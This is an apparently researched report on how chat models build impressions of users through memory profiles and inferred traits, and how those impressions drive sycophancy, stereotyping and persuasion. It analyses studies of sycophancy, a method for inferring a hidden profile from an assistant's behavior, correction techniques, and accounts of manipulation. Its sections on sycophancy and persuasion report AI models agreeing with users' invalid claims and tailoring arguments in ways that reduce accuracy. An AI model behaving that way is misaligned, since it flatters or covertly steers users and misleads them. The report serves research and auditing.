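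Another 7% contained data that the GDPR specially protects, most often about health. OpenAI's policy was not to save sensitive information unless the user asked, yet 35% of participants had a note about their health. These figures are rough because GPT-4o's labels for the legal categories matched the researchers' own only 74% of the time.

Dash and colleagues report that 84% of the notes were directly grounded in what users wrote, but they measured this by the share of a note's words that also appear in the user's history, so a wrong note can still score well. For example, "User hates Nirvana" would share a word with the request just as "User likes Nirvana" does.

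Their other measure, which is more informative, had GPT-4o rate how well each note followed from the user's history. It judged 77% of the notes to be stated or paraphrased, 14% logically inferred, 5% weakly supported (including the one about Nirvana) and 4% unsupported. The last two groups total roughly 185 notes. Some of these may have been correct, because GPT-4o couldn't see files that users had uploaded. But the history it saw included earlier notes about the user, so it could rate a note as well supported when the note only repeated an old mistake.

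It is less clear whether earlier notes influence later ones. On average, 63% of a note's words appeared in the user's messages from the same conversation, 70% once the researchers included earlier notes from that conversation, and 84% once they added notes from past conversations. The increases could come from old notes influencing new ones, but any longer text will also contain more of a note's words by chance. Comparing each note with an equally long set of notes about a different user would show how much of the increase is due to length.

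A trait could enter a profile unnoticed. For example, one participant asked for cheap meals that would give them more energy, and ChatGPT noted that the user wanted to improve "his energy levels". The request, as quoted, doesn't reveal the user's gender. The user may have mentioned it elsewhere, but a later model that reads "his" cannot determine whether the user stated their gender or ChatGPT guessed it.

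### Why agreement must be scored against the claim

A profile can affect an answer on any subject, but researchers have most closely studied its effect on agreement. Agreement alone is a poor measure of sycophancy, because a model should agree with a user who is right. If Tomás writes that cotton can shrink in its first wash, the model should confirm it, but it should object if he concludes that there is no point in washing cotton before cutting it.

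Let $v$ be the share of users' claims that are valid, and let $a_1$ and $a_0$ be the shares of valid and invalid claims that the model agrees with. The overall rate of agreement is

$$v\,a_1+(1-v)\,a_0$$

Suppose 80% of claims are valid, and a model without a profile agrees with 90% of the valid claims and 20% of the invalid ones, or 76% overall. A profile could raise the overall rate to 84% by making the model agree with every valid claim, which would be an improvement. It could also do so by leaving that rate at 90% and making the model agree with 60% of the invalid claims, three times as many as before.

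Judging whether the user is right also complicates the common explanation that sycophancy comes from training on human approval. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation on three collections of human ratings. Raters preferred the more agreeable of two answers more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, but this preference was often strongest where the user was right. When users made invalid moral claims, the gap was 23.4 points in favor of agreement in one collection and 2.3 points against it in another. Human approval can reward sycophancy, but this depends heavily on who rates the answers and what they rate.

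### Two weeks of real conversations

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of sycophancy. *Agreement sycophancy* means flattering users or agreeing with them too readily. *Perspective sycophancy* means reflecting their viewpoint too closely, for instance by explaining a tax policy to a conservative user the way a conservative would.

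Thirty-eight American students used a chatbot based on GPT 4.1 Mini for two weeks, sending an average of 90 messages each. To measure agreement sycophancy, Jain and colleagues then gave five models ten descriptions of personal conflicts, each ending with a question such as "Was I wrong?" The descriptions were adapted from Reddit posts in which the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong. An answer counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done something wrong. The models answered without context, with a student's conversations, or with a profile that a model had extracted from them.

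The table shows how often the answers were sycophantic without context, and the change in percentage points with each kind of context.

| Model | No context | With conversations | With profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | Not significant |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |

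For three of the models, a short profile had a much larger effect than the conversations it came from. But the profile also came with an instruction to personalize the answer, and the conversations didn't, so summarizing them in a profile may not be what strengthened the impression. Jain and colleagues suggest that the instruction may matter more than the information. Giving the models the same profile without the instruction would settle this.

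Some of the increase has nothing to do with the user. Adding unrelated synthetic conversations raised sycophancy by 5 points in GPT 4.1 Mini, 9 in Gemini and 15 in Llama. Real conversations raised it by 12 points in Gemini, so only about 3 of those points could be due to anything about the user. Llama's results are the least reliable, because the researchers discarded 38% of the real contexts and 55% of the synthetic ones after it responded with nonsense.

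The sizes of these effects are also uncertain because they come from a regression with separate terms for men, liberals and liberal men. Strictly speaking, they describe the eight students who were neither men nor liberals. The extra terms weren't significant, but a study of 38 people could easily miss a real difference between groups.

To measure perspective sycophancy, the students rated how closely political explanations written with and without their conversations as context reflected their views, on a four-point scale. The test covered only Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini, and did not include profiles. Context alone made no significant difference. The students also rated the accuracy of each model's guess at their politics, from −2 (very inaccurate) to +2 (very accurate). Each one-point increase in accuracy was associated with explanations that matched their views more closely, by 0.20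 points for Claude and 0.12 for GPT.

We'd expect this pattern if the models' impressions of the students' politics shaped the explanations. But it's a correlation, and students who talk about politics a lot may also give a model more material to echo. How well a model understood a student's personality made no significant difference to agreement sycophancy (whether the model took the student's side), so the two kinds of sycophancy may have different causes.

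### Matched and mismatched profiles

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested profiles on a larger scale, with 14 models and 3,298 messages, each written as if from a particular invented user and designed to draw the model's agreement. Each message contained a claim that the researchers had labelled in advance, for example as invalid or contested. A grading model classified each response on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation, and used this classification and the claim's label to judge whether any agreement was inappropriate. On 299 examples, it matched the majority verdict of three of the researchers 92% of the time.

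When a one-paragraph profile of the user came directly before the message, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 6.97 percentage points. It rose in every model, and the increase ranged from 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. A profile of a different user made little difference, so the presence of a profile alone can't explain the increase.

This may be because the models were trying to please a particular person, or because they treated the profile as evidence for the claim. Since the researchers wrote each message to suit its user, the matching profile was probably also the more relevant one. If a user with a long career in nursing makes a false claim about a medicine, a model might be deferring to their expertise rather than trying to please them. Varying the user's background and their attachment to the claim separately would help distinguish these explanations.

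Mismatched profiles had only a small effect, so a profile that describes someone else entirely seems unlikely to make a model more sycophantic. But real profiles usually get most things right and a few wrong, and the experiment didn't test profiles like that. A wrong profile can also do harm without making the model sycophantic, as with the heavy metal concerts.

The profile's effect weakened when more text separated it from the message. With about 32,000 tokens of unrelated science and programming questions in between, the profile added 3.87 points instead of 6.97. After an equally long conversation with the same user, it added only 1.82, perhaps because the conversation had already revealed much of what the profile contained. Many products put the profile at the start of the context, so its influence may be greatest on the first message of a new chat. Testers should measure it there as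 well as later in the conversation.

Even without a profile, conversations could also increase inappropriate agreement by 1.70 to 2.55 points, even when they were with a different user. The unrelated technical questions alone lowered it by 1.45 points. This decrease partly conflicts with Jain and colleagues' finding that impersonal conversations raised sycophancy in some models, but the two studies used different models, filler and messages.

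They also differ in the size of the profile's effect. Jain and colleagues' scenarios had no particular connection to the students' profiles, yet three models became 16 to 45 points more sycophantic. One plausible reason is that the models were told to personalize their answers. Another is that questions about who was right in a quarrel leave more room for sympathy than many factual claims do.

Neither study shows how often this happens in real products. Bhattacharjee and colleagues used complete profiles of invented people, but actual profiles are patchy. Their labels for the claims didn't include a plain "valid", so the experiment can't show whether a profile makes models better at accepting correct claims. A model that disputed everything would get a perfect score for avoiding inappropriate agreement. A fair test should include valid claims and count unjustified objections too.

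### Auditing a hidden profile from outside

If a product doesn't show its whole profile, a tester can try to infer the rest from what the product does. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents*, developed a method for this. They present it as an attack on privacy, which a restaurant or a business contact could carry out by exchanging ordinary messages with someone's AI assistant. An auditor can use the same steps:

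1. Make a request that leaves something open. For example, ask for a restaurant without mentioning diet. If the assistant recommends only vegetarian places, the profile may describe the user as vegetarian.
2. Repeat the request to see whether the choice was a fluke.
3. Change the task but leave the same thing open, for example by asking the assistant to arrange catering. If it orders vegetarian food again, the explanation no longer depends on anything specific to restaurants.
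4. Accept the claim only if at least one concrete choice supports it, a repeat or a different task confirms it, and no comparable choice contradicts it. The assistant can also settle the matter by directly linking its choice to the user. A choice that the request itself dictated doesn't count either way.

Li and colleagues scored the inferred claims against the profiles' contents using F1, which falls when claims are wrong or missing. Across four benchmarks and three memory systems, their method scored 0.62, while the best of seven existing attacks scored 0.10. Most of the advantage came from choosing each request based on earlier answers. In a smaller comparison with about 15 follow-up requests, this adaptive approach scored 0.65, while a fixed list scored 0.28.

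The method also worked on three commercial memory services, from Google, Amazon and Mem0. With only three requests per user, it scored 0.50, against 0.18 for the best alternative. In one case, when asked for lesser-known places in Iceland, an assistant recommended ones that suited photographers, and the method correctly inferred that the user was interested in travel photography. The researchers tested 20 facts per service, all of which they had confirmed were stored, so these scores don't show how much the services save.

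An auditor needs more certainty than an attacker, and in the smaller comparison more than a third of the accepted claims were wrong. The method also can't find a note that never affects a choice, although such a note matters less if the auditor wants to know whether the profile changes the answers.

A more serious gap is that the acceptance rule doesn't compare the assistant with one that has no profile. Suppose an assistant with a note about vegetarianism picks vegetarian food for 90% of open requests. If an assistant without a profile does so 10% of the time, each vegetarian choice multiplies the odds that the note exists by 9, and two independent choices multiply them by 81. If an assistant without a profile does so 60% of the time, two independent choices multiply the odds by only 2.25. The rule would accept the claim in both cases.

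People who audit their own accounts can easily make this comparison. ChatGPT offers unpersonalized temporary chats, and Claude lets users turn memory off for a single chat. Tomás could ask for his cycling-club biography in 20 new chats with memory on and 20 with it off. If the model calls him "she" in 15 of the first group and 2 of the second, the difference is very unlikely to be chance, and something in his saved information is affecting the answer. He should then look for the note responsible, which may not mention his gender, since "enjoys sewing" could be enough.

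## Correcting a wrong or unwanted impression

If Tomás deletes the note "enjoys sewing", his app may stop calling him "she", but only if the note was the cause and the app doesn't write it again. He can't change the other possible causes. The company that runs the app (the *deployer*) controls the instructions and profile the model receives, and the company that built the model (the *developer*) controls its activations and training.

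How to correct an impression depends on whether it is wrong or merely unwanted. Telling the model "I'm a man" corrects a wrong impression of the user's gender, but stated traits usually change answers more than implied ones. Someone who doesn't want gender to affect the advice at all therefore needs a different correction.

| Who acts | Correction | What it needs | Cost | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
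| User | State the fact | Noticing the error | One message | The error returns some turns later |
| User | Start a new conversation | Nothing | Useful context is lost | The first reply has the same error |
| User | Edit memory | Access to the notes | Old chats may have to go too | The note comes back |
| Deployer | Instruct the model | Control of the instructions | Possible side effects | Matched conversations still get different answers |
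| Deployer | Have the model ask first | A question whose answer matters | The user's time | Users' replies don't change the answer |
| Deployer | Withhold the profile | A way to recognize factual requests | Relevant facts may be missing | Advice ignores an allergy or illness |
| Developer | Change activations | A tested direction | Other traits may shift | The reading changes but the answers don't |
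| Developer | Control or train updating | Examples with known right answers | Training and testing | Real changes go unnoticed, or gains don't transfer |

### What a user can do

Telling the model the correct fact is the quickest way to correct its impression, but the correction may not last. In Neplenbroek and colleagues' experiment, probes on Gemma no longer classified many male users as male after those users had discussed stereotypically female topics.

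A correction also leaves the misleading cue in the context, along with every reply based on it. In *Mutable Transcripts*, Barry and Hines (2026) compare how chat apps deal with this. Gemini lets users edit only their latest message, while ChatGPT and Claude let them edit an earlier one, which starts a new branch of the conversation. Tomás could remove a misleading remark this way, but the new branch would also lack every useful turn after it.

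Barry and Hines built an alternative to ordinary chat in which the user describes a change and Gemini 2.5 rewrites the whole transcript to match, including the model's own replies. Seventeen people, most of them technology professionals, tried it on three tasks and rated it above ordinary chat on all five questions, including how confident they were that the chatbot would follow the correction later. In sample transcripts of the three tasks, an average of 71% of the text in the ordinary chats was obsolete, compared with none in the rewritten ones. But the study didn't measure whether later answers still reflected the old information. Correcting an impression of the user this way would also be harder than correcting a wrong date, because the model would have to find every reply that the impression had influenced.

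A new conversation removes all the old turns, though a saved profile can bring the impression back. If the first reply contains the same error, the user can try again with memory off. If the error persists, the cause is probably something in the request itself, such as the words "clothing design".

In ChatGPT, the option "Don't mention this again" makes future references less likely but leaves the source in place. OpenAI advises users who want to remove a memory completely to delete both the saved note and the chat where they first shared the information, as well as any copies in files or connected apps. If a user turns memory off and on again, ChatGPT may create new notes from the old chats. Tomás may therefore have to delete his sewing chats as well as the note.

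When a Claude user edits a memory entry, the change applies to every later conversation. Users can also pause memory, which keeps the entries for later, or reset it, which permanently deletes them all. According to Anthropic, a chat started with memory off adds nothing to memory, but Claude can still find it when searching past chats. Incognito chats don't appear in those searches.

### What a deployer can do

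A deployer can add instructions to the *system prompt*, the text the model receives before the user's first message. Instructions to ignore a trait or to be fair to every group have a poor record. One barely changed the salary gaps in the experiment by Neplenbroek and Sarti's team, and another backfired in half of the comparisons on tagged films in Yan and colleagues' experiment.

A system prompt can also cause the wrong impression. In an exploratory experiment, language models played users who didn't match the system prompt, such as an adult talking to a chatbot told to help young children. These users were supposed to reveal the mismatch only indirectly, for example by asking about pensions. Llama 3.3 70B mostly followed the prompt anyway. Its average score for adaptation fell from 5 to 4.25 when it was told to adapt to the user's needs and level.

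DeepSeek v4 Pro was less consistent. In one conversation, its written reasoning called the user's discussion of investments and maternity leave "complex adult stuff", then settled on explaining it in "kid terms". It adapted in other conversations, mainly when the prompt was wrong about the user's expertise. Those users tended to ask for simpler or more advanced material, so the model may have been following their requests without revising its impression.

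The experiment is thin evidence of how often each outcome occurs, because it covered 16 scenarios with Llama and 7 with DeepSeek, and the models playing the users often broke the rule against explicit requests. But the investment example is useful because the model's answer was wrong even though its reasoning showed a correct impression of the user. There was no wrong impression to correct, so the deployer would have to change the instruction, perhaps to "Most users are children, but if this one is clearly an adult, answer as you would for an adult." The experiment didn't test wording like this.

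Another option is to have the model ask before it assumes. A question that settles the matter is worthwhile if

$$p\,L>c$$

where $p$ is the probability that the assumption is wrong, $L$ is the loss if it is, and $c$ is the cost of asking. If a model is 70% sure that a recipe is for one person, and a mistake would waste ten minutes, assuming costs the user three minutes on average, so a question that takes half a minute is worth asking. It should be about whatever the answer depends on. If the model asks Tomás for his gender, it still has to guess what he wants to wear, but if it asks what he wants to wear, it doesn't need to know his gender.

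For factual questions, a deployer could pass on only the notes that affect which answer is correct. A user's kidney disease, for example, may change the right answer to a question about painkillers. The rest of the profile can be left out, since Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that a profile can make a model agree too readily, even with a lot of text between it and the question. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT already looks for personal context only when it is likely to improve the response, but context that makes an answer more pleasing won't always make it more accurate.

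### Letting users see and change the impression

Developers can change an impression directly by steering or projection, with the mixed results described earlier. TalkTuner, a dashboard built by Chen, Viégas, Wattenberg and colleagues in 2024, lets users do this themselves. A panel beside the chat shows the model's impression of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, with a confidence level for each. The reading probes update the panel during the conversation, so a mention of a transistor radio might move the user from "adult" to "older adult". If the user selects a different category, the software uses the control probe to steer the model towards it.

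Weaver (2025) reports in *Inside the Black Box* that seven of the 19 participants in the user study explicitly described the chatbot as more transparent. One participant said that if the impression was always there, it was better to see and adjust it than to have it hidden. Another was uncomfortable with the thought of an AI analyzing them. The researchers concluded that the dashboard helped people expose biased behavior and feel more in control.

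These results measure how a small group felt about the dashboard, not whether their corrections led to better answers. Garg's text-only results also cast doubt on the display's accuracy, since a high reading for "college educated" may reflect only how the user writes. The evidence for the controls is better, because steering changes the answers.

In 2025, Viégas and Wattenberg presented the dashboard at a Harvard workshop, where some participants worried that probes reflect stereotypes more than insight. Proposals at the workshop included using real conversations in future studies and giving users access to the traits that models infer about them.

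Two later displays show the model's own traits instead of its impression of the user. *Neural Transparency* (2025) predicts how strongly a custom chatbot will express certain traits. People who saw the predictions didn't try significantly more versions of their chatbot's instructions than people who didn't (an average of 1.64 versus 1.58). In *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026) tested a display that updates after every message. They had 246 people predict and then judge a chatbot's behavior on six traits, including sycophancy and toxicity. Both this display and a static one improved people's performance by about a third of a standard deviation, and the live display did significantly better. TalkTuner needs a similar test, in which users predict how an answer will change when they select a different category.

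### Controlling how much each message counts

Overriding an impression works only if someone notices that it is wrong. A developer can instead try to prevent bad updates, as Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) do with a system called CORE in *Toward Robust Personalized Alignment for LLMs*. Like Grundy, CORE keeps an explicit table of the user's preferences, with a probability for each possible value and for "unknown".

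For every message, CORE scores the evidence for each value and chooses one of three actions. It can *commit* the evidence to the table, *defer* it because its meaning is unclear, or *ignore* it. Only committed evidence changes the table, and a *gate* $g$ between 0 and 1 determines by how much. To compare two values, such as "vegetarian" and "eats meat", let the margin $M$ be the log-odds of the first against the second, and let $X$ be the evidence for the first over the second. Then

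$$M_t=M_{t-1}+g_t\,X_t$$

The new margin is the old margin plus the gate times the evidence. The gate depends on how relevant and clear the message is, whether it conflicts with the table, and how high the table's confidence already was.

Suppose a user has said they are vegetarian, and the margin is 3 (a probability of 95%). They then send eight messages about a barbecue for friends, each of which scores −0.5. Later they write "I've started eating meat again", which scores −6. The table shows the probability of "vegetarian" with three gates.

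| Gate | After the barbecue | After the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | 27% | 0.1% |
| Always 0.1 | 93% | 88% |
| 0 for the barbecue, 0.9 for the announcement | 95% | 8% |

With the gate fully open, the model treats a vegetarian as a meat-eater because their friends eat meat at a barbecue. Nearly closing the gate prevents this mistake, but the model then fails to register a plain statement. To handle both cases correctly, the gate has to let plain statements through and block evidence that is only about the user's friends.

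The open gate fails here only because the system counts eight messages about one barbecue as eight independent cues. If it scored them accurately, a gate of 1 would match Bayes' rule, while a gate of 0.1 would entrench the existing impression.

Zhang and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B to use CORE. On a test of adapting to preferences that users reveal during a conversation, it scored 82.9%, compared with 75.8% for the next-best method on the same model. In another test, users established a preference and then gave ambiguous cues or put pressure on the model. CORE modestly reduced the average probability placed on wrong values, from 12.6% to 10.1%. Removing the choice between the three actions raised the rate of unsupported commitments from 11.3% to 22.9%. The system adds only 23 milliseconds per message, but it requires labelled training examples and a list of preferences to track.

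The pressure test begins after the user has established a preference, so keeping that preference is usually right. When the pressure came first, CORE wrongly committed conflicting evidence 20.9% of the time, compared with 11.6% when a preference was already in place. But a system that holds back evidence because it conflicts with the table will keep wrong first entries as well as right ones, so testers should run the order-swap test on it. CORE also keeps no separate record of deferred evidence, so several weak signs of a real change may never combine to change an entry. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that CORE may adapt slowly when users express a change weakly.

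### Training a model to update

In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), Qiu, Sha and colleagues tried to teach models to update without an explicit table. In each of five rounds, a model recommends one of three flights to a simulated user, then learns which one the user chose. The flights differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. The 624 possible users differ in which of these features they care about, how much, and in which direction. After each round, the researchers tested the model on 100 new sets of flights.

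Bayes' rule is simple to apply here because the users always choose the flight that best fits their preferences. Each choice rules out every kind of user who would have chosen differently, and the remaining kinds stay equally likely. A program that works this way, the *Bayesian Assistant*, picked the right flight 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five.

Most of the language models hardly improved between the first round and the last. Gemma 2 9B scored 37% after both, when guessing would give 33%, while Llama 3 70B improved from 45% to 58%. Neither step-by-step reasoning nor extending the task to 30 rounds helped meaningfully. Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* explains that untrained models often use shortcuts, such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest option. Gemma scored so close to chance that it may have formed hardly any impression of the individual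 user, so its flat score doesn't necessarily mean that it failed to revise an early one.

The researchers then trained three of the smaller models in two ways. One version of each learned to reproduce the user's actual choices, and the other the Bayesian Assistant's recommendations, including its early mistakes. The table shows accuracy after the first and fifth rounds.

| Model | Untrained | Trained on users' choices | Trained on the Bayesian Assistant |
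|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% → 37% | 50% → 61% | 57% → 76% |
| Llama 3 8B | 36% → 38% | 48% → 62% | 57% → 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% → 37% | 43% → 53% | 55% → 68% |

The models learned more from training on the Bayesian Assistant's guesses than from training on the right answers. This is probably because one round often isn't enough to tell which flight a user will choose next. Training on the right answer therefore partly rewards luck, while the Bayesian Assistant's guess is the best the evidence allows.

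The training also transferred to other tasks. After training on the Bayesian Assistant, Gemma's accuracy rose from 37% to 66% for hotels and from 54% to 73% for shopping. The researchers also tested the models on the choices of 500 real people. The untrained models did well from the start, because most people's preferences are predictable, but they didn't improve with more information. The trained models did improve, and at least some of them outperformed the untrained ones.

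These scores don't show whether training improved the models' impression of the user or their use of it. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, including two of the original researchers, investigated this in *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs* (October 2026), focusing on Gemma. The version trained on the Bayesian Assistant made the same recommendation as the assistant 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the version trained on users' choices. Shuffling the first four rounds made no significant difference to either version, so both passed a form of the order-swap test.

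Linear probes could read the user's preferences from both versions, but more accurately from the Bayes-trained one. To test whether the models used this information, the researchers mixed in average activations from conversations with users who had a particular preference, such as for cheap flights. They then checked whether the recommendation changed when the new preference called for a different flight and stayed the same when it didn't. The Bayes-trained model scored 77%, while the other version scored 52%, close to chance.

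The version trained on users' choices didn't make full use of its own estimate of the user's preferences. When the researchers decoded that estimate and calculated the best flight from it, the result matched the Bayesian Assistant 78% of the time, nine percentage points more often than the model's own recommendations did. The same calculation added only two points for the Bayes-trained version. A correction can therefore improve a model's impression of a user without improving its answers as much.

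The intervention needed eight layers and 33 tokens to work. Changing one token at one layer did nothing, even in the Bayes-trained model.

The simulated users' preferences never changed during a conversation. Training on such users doesn't teach a model to allow for change, and might even make it rely too much on old evidence. The experiments also tested preferences for flights and products, so they don't show that the same training would correct an impression of someone's gender or age.

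*Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026) extends this kind of training to choosing which questions to ask. Before recommending a film, the model writes out its estimate of the user's preferences and a score for every film. This should make a wrong impression easier to find than if it were held only in the model's activations.

### Checking that a correction worked

Suppose the developer of the model behind Tomás's app wants to stop hints about gender from affecting sewing advice. Before the correction, the model recommends a skirt or dress to 30% of users who mention netball and 20% of those who mention rugby, based on 500 answers per group. The developer then sets every user's gender reading to the midpoint between the averages for men and women.

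The first check is to repeat the behavioral test. The shares are now 22% and 21%, so the gap has fallen from ten points to one. But with a standard error of 2.6 points, the 95% interval runs from about −4 to 6 points, so more than half of the original gap could remain. If the developer decided beforehand to accept a gap of up to three points, confirming a gap that small would take about 3,250 answers per group, assuming the estimate stays at one point. The test should also include some longer conversations and cues that weren't used to design the correction, such as names.

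Next, the developer measures the impression again. If the correction altered the direction the old probe reads, that probe is useless because it will give the midpoint for everyone. A new probe, trained on the corrected model's activations and compared with a text-only baseline, can show whether information about gender remains elsewhere in them. If it does, the correction may still have worked, because the aim was only to stop gender from affecting the advice. But the remaining information could affect other answers, so the behavioral test should cover other kinds of request. If the aim were instead to correct a wrong impression of Tomás, the reading should change to "man" and stay there when he goes back to talking about sewing.

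Finally, the developer checks whether the model still adapts to users when it should. The developer collects 1,000 conversations in which something about the user should change the answer. For example, beginners need simpler machines, left-handed users need different scissors, and a man who asks for a trouser pattern in his size needs men's measurements. The model handled 950 of these conversations correctly before the correction and 940 after it. This loss of one percentage point, with a standard error of about one point, looks acceptable.

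However, the average doesn't show that all ten additional errors are in the 50 conversations where a man states his gender and asks for trousers. The model got 48 of these right before the correction and 38 after it, a serious drop from 96% to 76%. The correction has weakened the effect of "I'm a man" as well as the effect of rugby and netball. The developer should reject the correction or apply it only when the user hasn't stated a gender, and then run all three checks again.

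## Judging whether tailoring serves the user or manipulates them

A developer who can strengthen or remove an impression still has to decide which of its effects to keep. Few people would object to a model giving Tomás men's measurements after he says he's a man. It's harder to say whether a model should simplify its wording for someone who seems new to a subject, or soften bad news for someone who seems upset.

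### The case for tailoring and the case against it

The main argument for tailoring is that one answer can't suit everyone. A nurse and a twelve-year-old who ask how insulin works need different explanations, and good pension advice depends on the person's age. The answers to some questions also depend on values. If everyone who asks whether to move a parent into a care home gets the same recommendation, the model's answer imposes one view of family duty on all of them.

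An untailored answer isn't neutral. In the models that Holmov and colleagues examined, the default user was a middle-income European man, so untailored answers may best suit users who fit that description.

Kirk and colleagues (2023) weighed the benefits and risks of personalized alignment, which means fitting a model's behavior to one person's preferences. They proposed letting users personalize a model within limits set by governments and by the companies that deploy it. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites their paper for one benefit, more satisfied users, and one risk, echo chambers.

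One objection to tailoring is that it can stereotype users. A guess based on group averages will be wrong for some people, and often for the same people every time. For example, a man who sews may repeatedly be taken for a woman. Tailoring can also give users unequal information, as the controlled tests of medical and factual questions showed. And an impression that helps a model explain something to a person may also help it find the argument that person is least able to resist.

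Wrong guesses can be worse than no guess. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), appeals for donations that a model had personalized for the wrong kind of person raised less than generic ones in both studies. Correctly personalized appeals beat generic ones in only one of the two. If a right guess gains the user $G$ and a wrong one costs $L$, tailoring is worthwhile only when the probability $p$ that the guess is right satisfies

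$$p>\frac{L}{G+L}$$

If a wrong guess does twice as much harm as a right one does good, guessing helps on balance only when the model is right more than two thirds of the time. Kimi K2.6's guesses about the gender of PRISM participants did not meet that threshold.

### Accounts of manipulation

Manipulation concerns how an influence works, so tailoring can make people worse off without manipulating them. In *Online Manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) distinguish manipulation from persuasion, which openly appeals to someone's judgment, and coercion, which removes the acceptable alternatives. Manipulation is *hidden* influence on someone's decisions, and it usually works by exploiting a weakness, such as a bias or a moment of distress.

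Nobody knows everything that shapes their decisions, but Susser and colleagues argue that this doesn't make nearly all influence hidden in the relevant sense, because people can make reliable assumptions about it. A smoker who sees a graphic warning on a cigarette packet can guess why it's there and roughly how it works, without knowing any psychology. If the alcohol industry had bribed officials to print the warnings so that smokers would drink instead, the influence would be hidden in that sense.

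This standard carries over well to chat models. Users can reasonably assume that an answer takes into account their question and what they said about themselves, but they probably don't assume that the facts in it depend on the model's guess about their politics.

For Susser and colleagues, targeting makes manipulation worse but isn't part of its definition. They also distinguish manipulation, which has to succeed, from *manipulative practices*, which a reasonable person should expect to succeed. This distinction lets a reviewer examine a practice without proving that it changed any particular user's mind.

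Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, describe four dimensions on which definitions of manipulation differ.

| Dimension | Meaning | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Incentive | Influencing people earns the system more reward in training | A system may never act on an incentive |
| Intent | The system behaves as if it reasons or plans about how the influence serves a goal | Researchers don't agree on how to measure this |
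| Covertness | People don't know how the system is trying to change them | Even designers don't fully understand their systems |
| Harm | The person would have been better off without the influence | People disagree about which changes are harmful |

Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably has to be covert. They argue that someone who knows about an influence has been persuaded if they accept it and coerced if they don't. This doesn't easily account for someone who can see that a chatbot is flattering them and gives in anyway.

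Klenk (2024), in *Rethinking Manipulation*, drops the requirement that manipulation be hidden. On this account, a manipulator wants a particular effect and doesn't care whether the method shows people good reasons. Making a subscription deliberately hard to cancel counts as manipulation, even though customers can see exactly what is happening. A politician who uses sound arguments only because they win votes is also manipulating people.

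### Whether a system without intent can manipulate

Susser and colleagues hold that manipulation requires intent. They argue that people expect accidents and natural causes to affect their choices, but don't expect anyone to meddle with them. On this view, if nobody at the company meant to steer Tomás towards skirts and the model has no intentions, he may have a complaint about stereotyping but not about manipulation.

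In Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024), philosophers give the opposite answer. They imagine an engineer who builds a video feed to show people what interests them, using viewing time as the measure of interest. The algorithm starts showing extremist propaganda because even people who are disgusted by the propaganda keep watching. The engineer never intended this, yet the viewers seem to have been manipulated.

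If manipulation doesn't require intent, the definition could cover far too much. The philosophers give the example of Daniel, who has recently stopped drinking, sees a stranger who resembles his former partner, and is overcome by a desire to get drunk. The stranger has bypassed his reason but hasn't manipulated him. They therefore require that the behavior exist partly because it influences people in this way. The feed shows propaganda because propaganda keeps people watching, but the effect on Daniel doesn't explain why the stranger looks that way.

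This condition is useful for chat models because it replaces a question about minds with one about training. A model might give conservatives conservative answers only because it learned to predict text, or because raters or users rewarded agreement. The answers could be identical in both cases, but only in the second would the model give them because of their effect on readers. Comparing the model before and after it was trained on human approval would help distinguish the two causes.

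Legal writers approach the problem differently. According to *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025), one can attribute intent to a system based on its designers' aims, the product's purpose, the user's intention or the foreseeable effects. Relying on foreseeable effects is closer to a test of negligence than of intent, but it may be the most practical option when a company has measured an effect and released the model anyway, since the company can hardly call that effect unforeseeable.

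The intention-free account seems better for most reviews because it points reviewers to evidence they can get, though it doesn't settle what intent is. Klenk's version is probably too broad to use alone, and Klenk acknowledges the risk of classifying too many generative AI systems as manipulative.

### Whether personal information makes a model more persuasive

People who fear hidden influence assume that knowing about someone helps a model change their mind. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), 900 people held short online debates with another person or with GPT-4. Some opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants' odds of agreeing more with their opponent afterward were 81.2% higher against GPT-4 with this information than against a human without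 it.

That comparison changes both the opponent and the information. Against GPT-4 *without* the information, the odds were already an estimated 21.9% higher than against a human. The contribution of the personal data is therefore

$$\frac{1.812}{1.219}\approx1.49$$

or an increase of about 49%. The original article reported this difference as statistically significant. In September 2026, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Author Correction*, fixed a calculation error, after which it was no longer significant (P = 0.07). The 95% interval runs from −2.9% to +127.6%, so the experiment is compatible with personal data making no difference and with it more than doubling the odds.

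*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), a much larger study, found that personalization made models only slightly more persuasive. In the study, 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with models instructed to persuade them. The researchers personalized some of the models by giving them the participant's initial opinion and the reasons for it, or by training them on such data along with demographic details. Personalization moved opinions by an extra 0.43 points on average on a 100-point scale, and by less than one point with every method. Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence raised its effect from 8.3 points to 10.6.

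The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. A reviewer should therefore be as careful with a tailored argument that relies on factual claims as with one that appeals to emotion.

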